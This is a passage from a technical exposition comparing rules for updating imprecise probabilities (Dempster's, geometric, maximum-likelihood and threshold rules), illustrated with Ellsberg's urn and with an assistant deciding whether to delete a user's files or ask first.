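where each sup is the highest probability over the core. Full Bayesian updating takes the highest value of the ratio p(A and E)/p(E), while Dempster's rule takes the ratio of the two highest values. To find the lower value, subtract the plausibility of "not A" from 1 and write v for the original belief function:

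v(A | E) = [v((A and E) or not-E) − v(not-E)] / [1 − v(not-E)].

For the urn, E is "not yellow". The 1/3 on {red} stays where it is, and the 2/3 on {black, yellow} moves to {black}. No mass is discarded, so black now has probability exactly 2/3 and red exactly 1/3. Both formulas give the same result for black, since (2/3)/1 = 2/3 and (2/3 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 2/3. The person therefore bets on black, whereas under full Bayesian updating they bet on red.

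Moral (2013) states that, for a belief function, the interval from Dempster's rule always lies inside the full Bayesian one. Dempster's rule is also simpler to apply in steps. Intersecting every set with E and then with F gives the same masses as intersecting once with "E and F", so it is enough to store the mass function between observations.

### The geometric rule

Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti discussed another way to condition a belief function in *On Using Random Relations to Generate Upper and Lower Probabilities* (1977). Their geometric rule keeps only the mass that already lies entirely inside E, and rescales it. Its lower probability is

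v(A | E) = v(A and E) / v(E).

In the urn, only the mass on {red} lies inside "not yellow", so red gets probability 1 and black 0. The rule requires v(E) to be positive and therefore fails when no mass lies inside the event.

Suppes and Zanotti distinguish uncertainty, a person's lack of knowledge about which underlying outcome occurred, from indeterminacy, which arises when an outcome is compatible with several results. Suppose someone tosses a new coin and a worn one, both fair, and counts the heads, but may misread the worn coin. If the new coin lands heads, the count is 1 or 2, and if it lands tails, the count is 0 or 1. The sets {1, 2} and {0, 1} each have mass 1/2.

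Now the person learns that the count is not 2. Dempster's rule cuts {1, 2} down to {1}, so the belief that the count is 1 becomes 1/2. The geometric rule discards {1, 2} because that set allowed a count of 2, and puts mass 1 on {0, 1}. Both rules can reduce uncertainty, but only Dempster's rule can also reduce indeterminacy.

Suppes and Zanotti recommended neither rule for inference. They thought that Dempster's theory lacked clear, intuitively appealing principles, but they had no replacement. *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities* (Augustin and Schollmeyer, 2021) describes both rules in terms of priors. When the capacity is convex, Dempster's rule gives the same bounds as applying Bayes' rule only to the priors in the core that made E most probable, which is maximum-likelihood updating. The geometric rule does the same with the priors that made E least probable. In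 the urn example, these are the priors with λ = 2/3 and λ = 0 respectively.

### Turning the user's action into a mass function

The assistant's set of priors over the three hypotheses can be written as masses. The best guess, weighted by 0.8, puts 0.4 on h1 (all old files gone), 0.24 on h2 (only duplicates gone) and 0.16 on h3 (archive kept). The remaining 0.2, which Q may distribute in any way, goes on the set of all three hypotheses.

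The evidence is harder to translate into a belief function because the unread deletion does not rule out any hypothesis, and the human model gives only the probability of the deletion under each one (0.8, 0.4 and 0.1). Gong and Meng, following Judea Pearl, note that belief functions often cannot express imprecise probabilities given in conditional form. The designers therefore have to choose how to encode the deletion.

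One choice is Smets's generalized Bayesian theorem, which he presented in *Belief Functions*. It computes beliefs about hypotheses from the beliefs about observations under each hypothesis. With ordinary likelihoods, the calculation treats each hypothesis separately. A user who wanted all old files gone would have deleted the folder with probability 0.8, in which case the deletion leaves h1 possible. With probability 0.2 such a user would have left the folder alone, in which case the deletion rules h1 out. Combining these separate pieces of evidence by Dempster's rule gives

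m(S) = the product of the likelihoods inside S × the product of (1 − likelihood) outside S.

For the set {h1, h2}, the mass is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288.

Shafer's 1976 book used another encoding, which divides each likelihood by the largest, giving 1, 0.5 and 0.125, and defines the plausibility of a set as the largest of these numbers among its members. The masses then lie on nested sets, with 0.5 on {h1}, 0.375 on {h1, h2} and 0.125 on all three. A belief function whose masses lie on nested sets is called consonant. Denœux (2022) explains and defends this encoding in *Likelihood-based belief function*.

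The table shows both encodings and the result of combining each with the prior masses.

| Set | Smets: action alone | Smets: combined | Consonant: action alone | Consonant: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.432 | 0.666 | 0.5 | 0.676 |
| h2 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0 | 0.162 |
| h3 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.027 |
| h1, h2 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.375 | 0.101 |
| h1, h3 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |
| h2, h3 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
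| all three | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.125 | 0.034 |
| empty set | 0.108 | dropped | 0 | dropped |

When the two belief functions are combined, the prior mass of 0.4 on h1 stays on h1 wherever it meets a set that contains h1. Under Smets's encoding those sets have a total mass of 0.8, so this contributes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The prior mass of 0.2 on the set of all three hypotheses contributes another 0.2 × 0.432 = 0.0864. The total for h1 is 0.4064, and dividing by 0.6104, the mass left after removing the empty set, gives 0.666.

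The lowest expected utility comes from placing each mass on the worst hypothesis in its set. Under Smets's encoding, deleting everything is worth

0.666 × 10 + 0.181 × 2 − 0.030 × 60 + 0.094 × 2 − (0.016 + 0.003 + 0.010) × 60 ≈ 3.67,

where the last term covers the three sets that mix h3 with another hypothesis. The consonant encoding gives about 3.64. Both values are higher than the 2.73 of full Bayesian updating and lower than the 5 for asking, so the assistant asks.

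Smets would use a different decision rule. In his model, a person holds beliefs as a belief function but converts it into a single probability distribution to make a decision, dividing each mass equally among the members of its set. Deleting everything then has an expected utility of 5.14 under his encoding and 5.53 under the consonant one, so the assistant would delete in both cases. In this example, the choice of decision criterion matters more than the choice of encoding.

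### Why the two encodings differ

Under both encodings, the plausibilities of the single hypotheses are in the ratio 8:4:1, the same as the likelihoods. If the designers had a single prior, either encoding would therefore give the same result as Bayes' rule. The encodings differ only in how the 0.2 on the set of all three hypotheses is handled.

To see the difference, suppose that a user deletes the folder when a random number u between 0 and 1 is below the likelihood for that kind of user. If the same u applies under every hypothesis, a deletion leaves all three hypotheses possible when u is below 0.1, h1 and h2 when u is between 0.1 and 0.4, and only h1 when u is between 0.4 and 0.8. No kind of user deletes the folder when u is above 0.8, so the deletion rules out those values. Dividing the lengths of the other three intervals, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, by their total of 0.8 gives the consonant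 masses. If each hypothesis has its own independent u, the result is Smets's formula.

The human model gives the same three probabilities in both cases, and observing the user could not show which representation is right, because each user wants only one thing. Denœux makes this criticism of Dempster's original method, which relies on such unobserved random variables. He argues that several representations fit the same statistical model and that only convenience favours one over another.

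The consonant encoding also follows from the assistant's set of priors without a random number. Among the priors over the six combinations of hypothesis and action, the highest probability of "h3 and a deletion" is 0.036, and the highest probability of a deletion is 0.592. Their ratio, 0.061, is the plausibility of h3 under the consonant encoding. Smets's encoding divides 0.036 by 0.6104, which is higher than the probability any prior in the set gives to a deletion.

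Denœux derives the consonant encoding from three principles: the likelihoods contain all the information in the data, combining the result with a single prior must agree with Bayes' rule, and one should choose the least committed belief function that satisfies these conditions. The last principle favours large sets where the evidence does not justify smaller ones, which is why the consonant encoding leaves 0.125 on all three hypotheses and Smets's leaves only 0.032.

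An uninformative observation shows how Smets's formula commits too much. Suppose the assistant watches a coin land heads, which has probability 1/2 under every hypothesis. The consonant encoding puts mass 1 on the set of all three hypotheses, so the assistant's beliefs don't change. Smets's formula spreads the mass evenly over all eight subsets, including the empty one, and the worst-case value of deleting everything rises from −17.12 to −14.28. If the assistant keeps watching coin tosses, its ambiguity disappears, and its beliefs settle at about (0.43, 0.31, 0.26). The statistician John Aitchison raised the same objection to Dempster's method in 1968, and Shafer conceded the point.

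With the consonant encoding, the result instead depends on whether repeated observations are encoded together or separately. Suppose that the user deletes one folder unread and leaves another alone, and that the probabilities of leaving a folder alone are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Encoding the two actions together gives deleting everything a worst-case value of −6.13, while encoding them separately and combining the results by Dempster's rule gives −4.64. Smets's theorem gives −4.00 either way, because its masses for independent observations combine into the masses for the joint observation.

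According to Denœux, Shafer later rejected the consonant encoding because of this inconsistency. Denœux answers that Dempster's rule may be the wrong tool for independent observations from one statistical model, but grants that nobody has convincingly explained why. For a finite number of hypotheses, Walley's *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence* (1987) identifies which encodings allow Dempster's rule to combine independent observations and which agree with Bayes' rule.

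Shafer's *Belief Functions and Parametric Models* (1982) bases the choice of belief function on the evidence for the statistical model that supplies the likelihoods. He suggests Smets's model when the hypotheses are diseases and doctors have long experience with each one, and perhaps only the consonant encoding when the evidence for the model is scanty. For the assistant, separate studies of users with each kind of preference would support Smets's encoding. If the designers merely guessed the three numbers, the consonant encoding is more defensible.

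### What the rule presupposes

Dempster's rule multiplies masses, which makes sense only if the sources of error in the two bodies of evidence are unrelated. In his 1976 book, Shafer required "entirely distinct bodies of evidence" and a list of possibilities detailed enough to show how they bear on each other. Suppose one clue suggests that a burglar was an insider and another that the burglar was tall. If an insider could have used a stool, the list must separate the cases with a stool from those without one. The assistant's designers would violate the requirement of distinct evidence if they estimated both the prior masses and the human model from the same records of user behaviour, because the rule would count those records twice.

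Critics found the requirement vague. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory at least has machinery for deciding whether data are independent. Shafer replied that a Bayesian also has to make an intuitive judgement before using that machinery. Bayes justified his rule with a bet on A that is called off if B does not happen. Someone who keeps the same odds after learning B has judged that how the news arrived is unrelated to the uncertainty about A.

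The treatment of missing information is more contentious. In *Belief in Belief Functions* (2013), Kathryn Laskey traces the difference from a Bayesian model to the parts of the evidence that have no specified probabilities, which a belief function does not condition on. In the urn, the unspecified part is q, the share of black among the 60 non-red balls. A Bayesian who learns that the ball is not yellow multiplies the 2/3 for a non-red ball by q, because a non-red ball would have been yellow with probability 1 − q. Dempster's rule moves the whole 2/3 to black, as if q were 1. The geometric rule's result corresponds to q = 0. Gong and Meng argue that every rule for updating imprecise probabilities must make some such assumption about the missing information.

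Whether this is a mistake depends on what the masses mean. If they are bounds on the true probability of each colour, Dempster's rule can give a false answer. With 30 black balls in the urn, the true probability of black after the announcement is 1/2, but the rule gives exactly 2/3. Augustin and Schollmeyer quote a 1990 paper in which Shafer warned that combining such bounds by Dempster's rule is likely to give "erroneous and misleading results".

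Shafer instead compares evidence to a coded message. Someone draws a code at random, with known probabilities, and sends a message whose meaning depends on the code. The receiver does not know which code was used, but gives each possible meaning the probability of the code that would produce it. After learning more, the receiver rules out any code that would make the message false and otherwise keeps these probabilities. For the urn, the codes are "a red ball" with probability 1/3 and "a non-red ball" with probability 2/3, and neither contradicts "not yellow". But an announcement about colour is evidence about whether the ball was red, and nothing in the urn example justifies keeping the 1/3 and 2/3. The comparison fits a witness better, because the witness's reliability does not depend on whether Phil has an alibi.

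Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) dispute Shafer's separation of belief functions from probability. In *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, they argue that Dempster's rule is inherently probabilistic and extends Bayes' rule. The objection about bounds still applies if one takes the masses to describe a set of priors, as the assistant's designers do.

### Shafer on updating

Shafer's doubts extend to conditioning in general, including Bayesian conditioning. In *Two Theories of Probability* (1981), he argued that people usually cannot anticipate their evidence, so they have no probability for it in advance. In his *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, he avoids the word "updating" because he thinks it supports the fiction that Bayesians condition on information as it comes along. He points out that in serious Bayesian studies, the analyst decides which evidence counts as old and which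 as new, and often looks for evidence to support the prior after obtaining the "new" evidence.

He argues that, strictly, conditioning needs a protocol, a set of rules about what a person may learn and when. In the three prisoners puzzle, a guard chooses which fellow prisoner to name, and both Bayesians and users of Dempster's rule can go wrong if they leave out the protocol.

Shafer (2021), in *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating*, considers someone who will learn the answers to three yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. There are 8 possible sequences of answers and therefore 256 events, but the person can be in only 7 situations before the last answer arrives, and only these call for new probabilities. Shafer calls a method for updating on any event "illusory". He concludes that people also need ways to weigh evidence they did not foresee, which is the purpose for which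 he and Dempster had proposed their methods.

If the assistant sees what the user does with every folder, it has a protocol, because the human model covers both possible observations. If the user shows it only some folders, or a log records deletions but not the folders left alone, the probability of seeing an unread deletion also depends on what gets shown or logged. The likelihoods of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 are then the wrong inputs for Smets's theorem, the consonant encoding and Bayes' rule.

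## Keeping only the likeliest priors: the maximum-likelihood rule and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Maximum-likelihood updating uses the evidence to decide which priors to keep, and then applies Bayes' rule to those. After an event E, the survivors are the priors that made E most probable,

C*(E) = { p in C : p(E) ≥ q(E) for every q in C },

and an act is now worth its lowest expected utility over their updated versions. If all the priors gave E the same probability, they all survive, and the result is the same as under full Bayesian updating. Otherwise the person discards every prior below the maximum, however close it came.

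If the announcement for Ellsberg's urn is "not yellow", the maximum-likelihood rule keeps only the prior with λ = 2/3. Under that prior the urn has no yellow balls, so the announcement was certain. Black now has probability 2/3 and red 1/3, so the person bets on black. Someone who had thought black and yellow equally common would now give black probability 1/2.

Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only one of the assistant's priors, (0.6, 0.24, 0.16), the corner with Q on h1, because it gave the unread deletion the highest probability, 0.592. Deleting everything is then worth 6.81 and asking is worth 5, so the assistant deletes. Under full Bayesian updating, deleting was worth 2.73 and the assistant asked. An act's value under maximum-likelihood updating is never lower than under full Bayesian updating, because the worst case is taken over a subset of the same priors.

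### Fixing one payoff outside the event

In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from preferences. The ranking of two acts before the evidence can depend on what both would pay outside E, so they fix one act in advance and use its payoffs outside E in every comparison. The ranking of these altered acts before the evidence then becomes the ranking of the original acts given E. They call this an f-Bayesian rule, where f is the fixed act. Each choice of f gives a different rule. In the urn, a fixed act that pays less than 1/2 on yellow leads to a bet on red, and one that pays more leads to a bet on black.

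They then asked which of these rules leave the person with preferences of the same kind as before, and took Choquet expected utility as that kind. Suppose an act pays utilities x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ on the events A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ. Its Choquet expected utility is the sum of

xᵢ × [v(A₁ or … or Aᵢ) − v(A₁ or … or Aᵢ₋₁)].

The weight of a payoff is the increase in the capacity when the payoff's event is added to the events with better payoffs, so it depends on how the payoff ranks within the act. In the urn, black has weight v(black) = 0 if it pays more than the other colours. If yellow pays more than black and red pays less, black has weight v(black or yellow) − v(yellow) = 2/3.

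An intermediate payoff outside E causes trouble because it is higher than the other payoffs of some acts and lower than those of others. Suppose yellow always pays 1/2 and the person compares bets on red and black at two payoff levels.

| Bet | Win 1, lose 1/2 | Win 1/2, lose 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Black | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Red is better than black in the first column of values and worse in the second, although the only change is that every payoff on "not yellow" is 1/2 lower in the second. A person with Choquet or maxmin preferences never reverses a ranking when all payoffs fall by the same amount. So no capacity or set of priors can represent the ranking this rule produces after the announcement.

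If the payoff outside E is the best possible, with utility 1, the problem disappears because not-E ranks first in every act. The event not-E then adds v(not-E) to the value of every altered act, which cancels out of all comparisons. The weights inside E come from v((A and E) or not-E) − v(not-E), and dividing by 1 − v(not-E) makes them add up to 1, which gives Dempster's formula for conditioning a capacity. If the payoff is the worst possible, with utility 0, not-E always ranks last, the weights inside E come from v(A and E), and dividing by v(E) gives the geometric rule. According to the summary of the theorem in Wang's *Conditional preferences and updating* (2003), an f-Bayesian rule that keeps the person within Choquet expected utility must assume the highest or the lowest possible payoff on the event that did not happen.

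Gilboa and Schmeidler preferred to assume the best payoff outside E for a person who is averse to ambiguity, and called the resulting rule pessimistic. Pires explains their choice by saying that the person ranks acts as if the best possible outcome would have followed had E not occurred, so the ranking reflects disappointment that E occurred. Cheng adds that this fits the maxmin criterion, under which a person who would receive the best outcome outside E gives E the highest probability the priors allow, and so gives that outcome the lowest.

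The person is pessimistic about having learned E, however, not about the acts still available. In the urn, the assumption that makes the announcement unsurprising also raises the value of a bet on black from 0 to 2/3. The imagined payoff also need not match the real one. Dow and Werlang, in *The ex-Ante non-optimality of the Dempster-Schafer updating rule for ambiguous beliefs*, object to Gilboa and Schmeidler's justification, arguing that the rule is generally not optimal from the person's standpoint before the evidence arrives. If the assistant would in fact have received 0 had the user left the folder alone, its best plan was to ask, and after the deletion it departs from that plan.

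### Why the rule matches Dempster's

Gilboa and Schmeidler defined maximum-likelihood updating separately, for sets of priors. They proved that it agrees with the best-payoff rule whenever both theories describe the person, which requires the set of priors to be the core of a convex capacity. They offered this result as a foundation for classical statistics, where maximum likelihood is a standard way to estimate an unknown quantity by picking the value that makes the data most probable.

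The proof depends on a way of building priors that lie in the core. List the states in any order s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and give each state the amount by which it raises the capacity of the states before it:

p(sᵢ) = v(s₁, …, sᵢ) − v(s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁).

These numbers add up to 1, and the first i states together have probability exactly v(s₁, …, sᵢ). To check that p is in the core, take any event B and add its states one at a time in the same order. Each state now joins a subset of the collection it joined in the definition of p. Because v is convex, a state raises v at least as much when it joins a collection as when it joins a subset of that collection. So p(B) is at least v(B) for every event B, as the core requires.

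Now list the states outside E first, then those in both A and E, and then the rest. The prior built from this order gives not-E its lowest possible probability, v(not-E), so it gives E the highest, 1 − v(not-E), and survives. It also gives the event "(A and E) or not-E" its lowest possible probability. Subtracting one from the other, its probability for "A and E" is

v((A and E) or not-E) − v(not-E).

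No surviving prior can assign a lower value, because each assigns exactly v(not-E) to not-E and at least the lower bound to the combined event. All the surviving priors also have the same divisor in Bayes' rule, 1 − v(not-E). Dividing by it yields Dempster's formula, so the two rules give every event the same lower probability.

The argument also covers acts. If not-E comes first and the states in E follow from best payoff to worst, one surviving prior reaches every bound that enters the Choquet integral. The two rules therefore give every act the same value. Because the values that a closed, convex set of priors gives to all acts determine the set, the two sets of updated priors are equal.

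In the urn example, not-E is the event that the ball is yellow. Listing the colors in the order yellow, black, red gives them probabilities 0, 2/3 and 1/3, which is the prior with λ = 2/3. Black has probability 2/3 under both rules.

Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Dempster-Shafer Updating and Additivity of the Core*, give a shorter proof for belief functions. They consider a process that first draws a set of states, with the masses as probabilities, and then picks a state from that set by an unknown method. Each prior in the core corresponds to a guess about the method. The guesses that make E most probable are those under which every set that overlaps E always yields a state inside E. For the urn, this means that a non-red ball is always black. Bayes' rule then drops the sets that lie wholly outside E and rescales the rest, as Dempster's rule does when it moves mass.

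Ui and Kajii (2005) proved the converse in *Equivalence of the Dempster-Shafer rule and the maximum likelihood rule implies convexity*. If the two rules agree for a capacity and its core, the capacity must be convex.

### When hypotheses come with likelihoods

Convexity often fails in problems like the assistant's, where the human model fixes the probability of each action under each hypothesis. For example, suppose the assistant has ruled out h3 and knows nothing about whether the user wants all old files gone (h1) or only the duplicates (h2), so the probability q of h1 can be anything from 0 to 1. The user deletes a folder unread with probability 0.8 under h1 and 0.4 under h2.

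| Event | Probability | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| A: the user deletes the folder | 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) | 0.4 |
| B: h1 and a deletion, or h2 and no deletion | 0.8q + 0.6(1 − q) | 0.6 |
| A or B | 0.8q + (1 − q) | 0.8 |
| A and B: h1 and a deletion | 0.8q | 0 |

Convexity requires the last two values to add up to at least as much as the first two, but 0.8 + 0 is less than 0.4 + 0.6.

When the user deletes the folder, the three rules give different probabilities for h1. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only q = 1, so the assistant is certain of h1. Full Bayesian updating leaves the probability of h1 anywhere from 0 to 1. Dempster's rule, applied to the lower probabilities, gives h1 a probability of at least (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. Here 0.2 is the lowest probability that the user leaves the folder alone, and 0.6 is the lowest probability that either h1 is true and the user deletes the folder,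 or the user leaves it alone.

The equivalence proof requires a single prior that reaches both of those bounds. No prior in the set does, because 0.2 requires q = 1 and 0.6 requires q = 0. A prior in the core of the lower probabilities can reach both, but only by changing the odds of a deletion under some hypothesis, which the human model does not allow.

The assistant's full set of priors has the same defect. Adding every state with h3 to both A and B gives lowest probabilities of 0.656 and 0.744 for the enlarged events, 0.88 for their union and 0.48 for their overlap, and 0.88 + 0.48 is less than 0.656 + 0.744. Applying Dempster's rule to the lower probabilities over the six combinations of hypothesis and action gives the same result as the consonant encoding. Under Dempster's rule, deleting is worth 3.64 and the assistant asks, whereas under maximum-likelihood updating it deletes.

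Dempster's rule uses two priors to get its upper bound of 0.061 for h3. It divides the probability of "h3 and a deletion" under the corner with Q on h3 by the probability of a deletion under the corner with Q on h1. The maximum-likelihood rule takes both probabilities from the corner with Q on h1, which gives 0.016/0.592 = 0.027. Because the two rules disagree for this assistant, we cannot use Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem to justify either one by the other.

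### An axiom that covers every set of priors

The best-payoff axiom requires that if a person finds f as good as a constant x after learning E, then before learning E they are indifferent between "f on E, the best payoff elsewhere" and "x on E, the best payoff elsewhere". Pires's axiom has the same form but uses x as the payoff outside E.

Cheng shows that the best-payoff axiom can fail under maximum-likelihood updating when the set of priors is not the core of a convex capacity. The example is the earlier triangle of priors, which is smaller than the core of its lower probabilities. Its first corner splits the probability evenly between states 1 and 3, its second splits it evenly between states 2 and 3, and its third makes all three states equally likely. The event E consists of the first two states, and payoffs run from 0 to 1. The third corner gives E its highest probability, 2/3, so the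 rule keeps only that corner. An act f that pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second is then worth 1/2.

Before the evidence, "f on E, 1 elsewhere" is worth 1 at the first corner, 1/2 at the second and 2/3 at the third, so its value is the lowest of these, 1/2. The constant 1/2 on E with 1 elsewhere is worth 3/4, 3/4 and 2/3, so its value is 2/3. The axiom requires these two values to be equal, but they differ because the worst case for the altered f is at the second corner, which the rule then discards.

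A larger payoff outside E repairs this. With payoff x there, the altered f is worth x/2 at the second corner and 1/3 + x/3 at the third. The third corner becomes the worst case once x reaches 2, and at x = 2 both altered acts are worth 1. If f paid 2 in the first state instead of 1, the threshold would be 4. In general, compare a surviving prior p* that gives f its lowest value with any discarded prior p. The payoff outside E must be at least

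[f's contribution from E under p* − f's contribution from E under p] / [p*(E) − p(E)],

where the contribution is the sum of f's utilities over the states in E, weighted by their probabilities. The threshold is the largest of these ratios over the corners of the set, or x if that is larger. A discarded prior that came close to the maximum makes the denominator small and can push the threshold very high.

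Cheng therefore replaces "the best payoff" with "a sufficiently good consequence" for the act and event in question, and uses hedging to define it without reference to priors. An act that pays one fixed amount on E and a larger fixed amount outside it always has its worst case at a prior that makes E most probable. If the altered f also has its worst case at such a prior, mixing the two acts provides no hedge, and the person remains indifferent. Otherwise, a suitable mixture provides a hedge and breaks the indifference. A payoff is sufficiently good if neither it nor any better payoff allows such a hedge.

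With this replacement, the axiom holds exactly when the person uses maximum-likelihood updating. Cheng proves this for maxmin preferences when every prior gives E positive probability, the set has finitely many corners and utility has no upper limit. If the person uses maximum-likelihood updating, the altered f has its worst case at a surviving prior. Its value there is p*(E) × u(x) plus the contribution from outside E, which is also the value of the altered constant act. The proof of the converse uses a separating act, as Pires's did. If the person's updated set differs from the updated survivors, some act f has different values over the two sets, and the altered f and the altered constant act then have different values before the evidence. According to Cheng, nobody had previously found an axiom for the rule under general maxmin preferences.

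Both technical conditions can be dropped. If utility is bounded above, one can shrink the payoffs of f until the best available payoff is large enough by comparison. If the set of priors has a curved boundary with infinitely many corners, there may be no finite threshold. An approximate version of the axiom covers this case by requiring only that the gap between the two altered acts become arbitrarily small as the payoff outside E grows.

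For the assistant, deleting everything contributes 4.03 from E at the surviving corner, 2.59 at the corner with Q on h2 and 1.23 at the corner with Q on h3. The ratios are 1.44/0.08 = 18 and 2.80/0.14 = 20, so leaving the folder alone would need a payoff of 20 to count as sufficiently good. With that payoff, the plan to delete beats the plan to ask, in agreement with the maximum-likelihood rule. But the best payoff in the example is 10, which makes the plan to delete worth 6.71 and the plan to ask 7.04, so under the original best-payoff rule the assistant asks. The plan to delete wins only when the payoff is above about 12.3. Explaining the choice to delete as disappointment would therefore require the assistant to be disappointed at missing an outcome better than any it could have had.

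### What the discarded priors could have shown

Two arguments support judging priors by the evidence. Wang points out that learning which state occurred differs from learning about the probability law behind the states. With a single prior, Bayes' rule handles both, but someone who can't put probabilities on the possible laws may need a separate method for learning about them. Cheng makes a related argument, citing the statistician I. J. Good, who thought a minimax decision reasonable only if the person making it finds its least favourable prior reasonable. If the evidence has made that prior look implausible, the person has a reason to stop using it.

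These are reasons for discarding priors that predicted the evidence badly, but maximum-likelihood updating also discards priors that predicted it almost as well as the best ones. Cheng notes that a person might reasonably drop a prior that gave the evidence a tiny probability and keep one that came close to the maximum, and proposes a compromise rule that allows this.

Near ties in likelihood make the assistant's decision unstable. Suppose the designers had put the probability of an unread deletion under h2 at 0.79 instead of 0.4, just below the 0.8 for h1. The corner with Q on h1 survives, deleting everything is worth 6.15, and the assistant deletes. At 0.81, the corner with Q on h2 survives instead, deleting is worth 4.26, and the assistant asks. Under full Bayesian updating, deleting is worth 2.60 in both cases. Estimating a probability near 0.8 to within 0.01 takes well over a thousand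 observations, so the designers would rarely know which hypothesis made an unread deletion more likely.

Maximum-likelihood updating can also produce certainty from scant evidence. Hill (2022), in work that began as the draft *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (2019), objects that existing rules either learn nothing from new information or jump to a precise belief, however scant the information is. Both faults appear in the two-hypothesis example, where a single deletion, only twice as probable under h1 as under h2, leaves the assistant fully ignorant under full Bayesian updating and certain of h1 under maximum-likelihood updating. If the user had left the folder alone, the maximum-likelihood assistant would have been just as certain of h2. Once the assistant is certain, updating by Bayes' rule cannot change its belief, so the order in which observations arrive can matter.

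Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, shows how maximum-likelihood updating affects a person who dislikes ambiguity. Each of two urns holds a black ball, a white ball and a third ball that is either black or white. In the risky urn, a fair coin decided the third ball's colour. The person doesn't know how the third ball in the ambiguous urn was chosen, so they consider every probability from 0 to 1 that it is black. To them, a bet that pays 1 if the next ball is black is worth 1/2 on the risky urn and 1/3 on the ambiguous urn, so they prefer the risky one.

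Now someone draws a black ball from each urn and puts it back. For the risky urn, the probability that the third ball is black rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the bet is worth 5/9, about 0.56. For the ambiguous urn, the rule keeps only the likeliest prior, which gives the third ball probability 1 of being black, and the bet is worth 2/3. The person now prefers the ambiguous urn, although the draws gave the same information about each urn. Someone with a single prior of 1/2 for the third ball in each urn would have been indifferent between the urns both before and after the draws.

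Heyen also compares two people with sets of different sizes. One considers every probability from 0 to 1 that the third ball is black, and the other only those from 1/4 to 3/4. Before the draw, the bet on the ambiguous urn is worth 1/3 to the first person and 5/12 to the second, who faces less ambiguity. After the black draw, it is worth 2/3 to the first and 13/21, about 0.62, to the second. The person who was more cautious before the draw is now less cautious than the other. This cannot happen under full Bayesian updating, because a set of priors that contains another still contains it after both are updated.

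Heyen grants that the person still takes the worst case over the priors that remain, so the preference for the ambiguous urn does not contradict ambiguity aversion. The draw is only twice as probable with a black third ball as with a white one, so it cannot justify certainty that the third ball is black, even if one could argue that the draw should count for more in the ambiguous urn, where the person has no other evidence.

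The assistant has the same problem. Its designers gave it a set of priors because they did not trust their best guess. After the unread deletion, deleting everything is worth 5.63 with the best guess alone and 6.81 with the set and maximum-likelihood updating. The rule gives all of the 0.2 of weight that the designers left open as a precaution to the hypothesis most favourable to deleting, so the assistant becomes more confident, although the set was meant to make it more cautious.

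A looser cutoff does not always prevent the reversal. Heyen's own calculations use a milder rule that keeps every prior that gave the evidence at least 4/5 of the highest probability. The bet on the ambiguous urn is then worth 7/12, about 0.58, still more than the risky urn's 0.56. A cutoff below 3/4 would prevent the reversal in this example, but for any cutoff above zero, Heyen constructs larger urns and a longer run of black draws that produce a reversal of this kind. After a long enough run, the prior that puts probability 1 on the blackest possible urn gives the draws a so much higher probability than any more moderate prior does that all the priors of a moderate person fall below the cutoff. Heyen's alternative is full Bayesian updating from a set in which no prior puts probability 1 on a single composition of the urn, so that the person can still learn.

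## Rules that drop only some of the priors

Heyen's cutoff of 4/5 belongs to a family of rules that lie between the two extremes. After an event E, the person keeps a prior p if

p(E) ≥ ρ × (the highest probability that any prior in C gives E),

and applies Bayes' rule to the priors that pass. The threshold ρ is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 every prior passes, which is full Bayesian updating, and at 1 only the likeliest priors pass, which is maximum-likelihood updating. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, used such a test to model how people learn over time. Kovach found axioms for it and calls it partial Bayesian updating.

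### Kate's experts under a threshold

Kate's three experts gave probabilities of 5/12, 10/12 and 11/12 to the news that the economy is not growing. The first expert passes only if the threshold ρ is at most 5/11, and the second only if ρ is at most 10/11. If ρ is 1/2, Kate ignores the first expert and keeps the second, which Kovach thinks a sensible saver might want to do.

Dropping the first expert doesn't change her beliefs, however, because the first two forecasts both imply a probability of 1/5 for a shrinking economy. The range stays at 1/5 to 7/11 until ρ exceeds 10/11. Above that, the lowest probability comes from a mixture of the second and third forecasts and equals 5 − 48/(11ρ), which is 0.41 at ρ = 0.95.

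In an urn example of Kovach's, updating with a threshold produces a strict preference where full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating both produce indifference. The probabilities of red, blue and yellow are some mixture of (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and Kate learns that the ball is not yellow. Full Bayesian updating puts the probability of red between 1/4 and 3/4, so bets on red and blue are both worth 1/4. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the first prior, and both bets are worth 1/2. With ρ = 1/2, Kate drops the third prior and the mixtures near it. The probability of red then runs from 0.3 to 0.75, so she prefers the bet on red, worth 0.3, to the bet on blue, worth 0.25.

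### Where the assistant switches

Under the assistant's priors, the probability of the unread deletion ranged from 0.452 to 0.592. The ratio of the lowest to the highest is 0.76, so a threshold up to 0.76 keeps every prior and the assistant asks. A higher threshold drops the priors near the third corner, where Q is concentrated on h3 (archive kept).

The worst prior that remains lies on the edge between the first and third corners. A prior that lies a fraction t of the way along this edge is (0.6 − 0.2t, 0.24, 0.16 + 0.2t). It gives the unread deletion probability 0.592 − 0.14t, and after Bayes' rule deleting everything is worth

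(4.032 − 2.8t) / (0.592 − 0.14t).

This equals 5, the value of asking, when t = 1.072/2.1 ≈ 0.51. That prior gave the deletion a probability of 0.5205, which is 0.88 of the maximum. The assistant therefore asks when ρ is below about 0.88 and deletes when it is above. The second corner doesn't change this, because deleting is worth 5.06 there.

### Two axioms for the threshold

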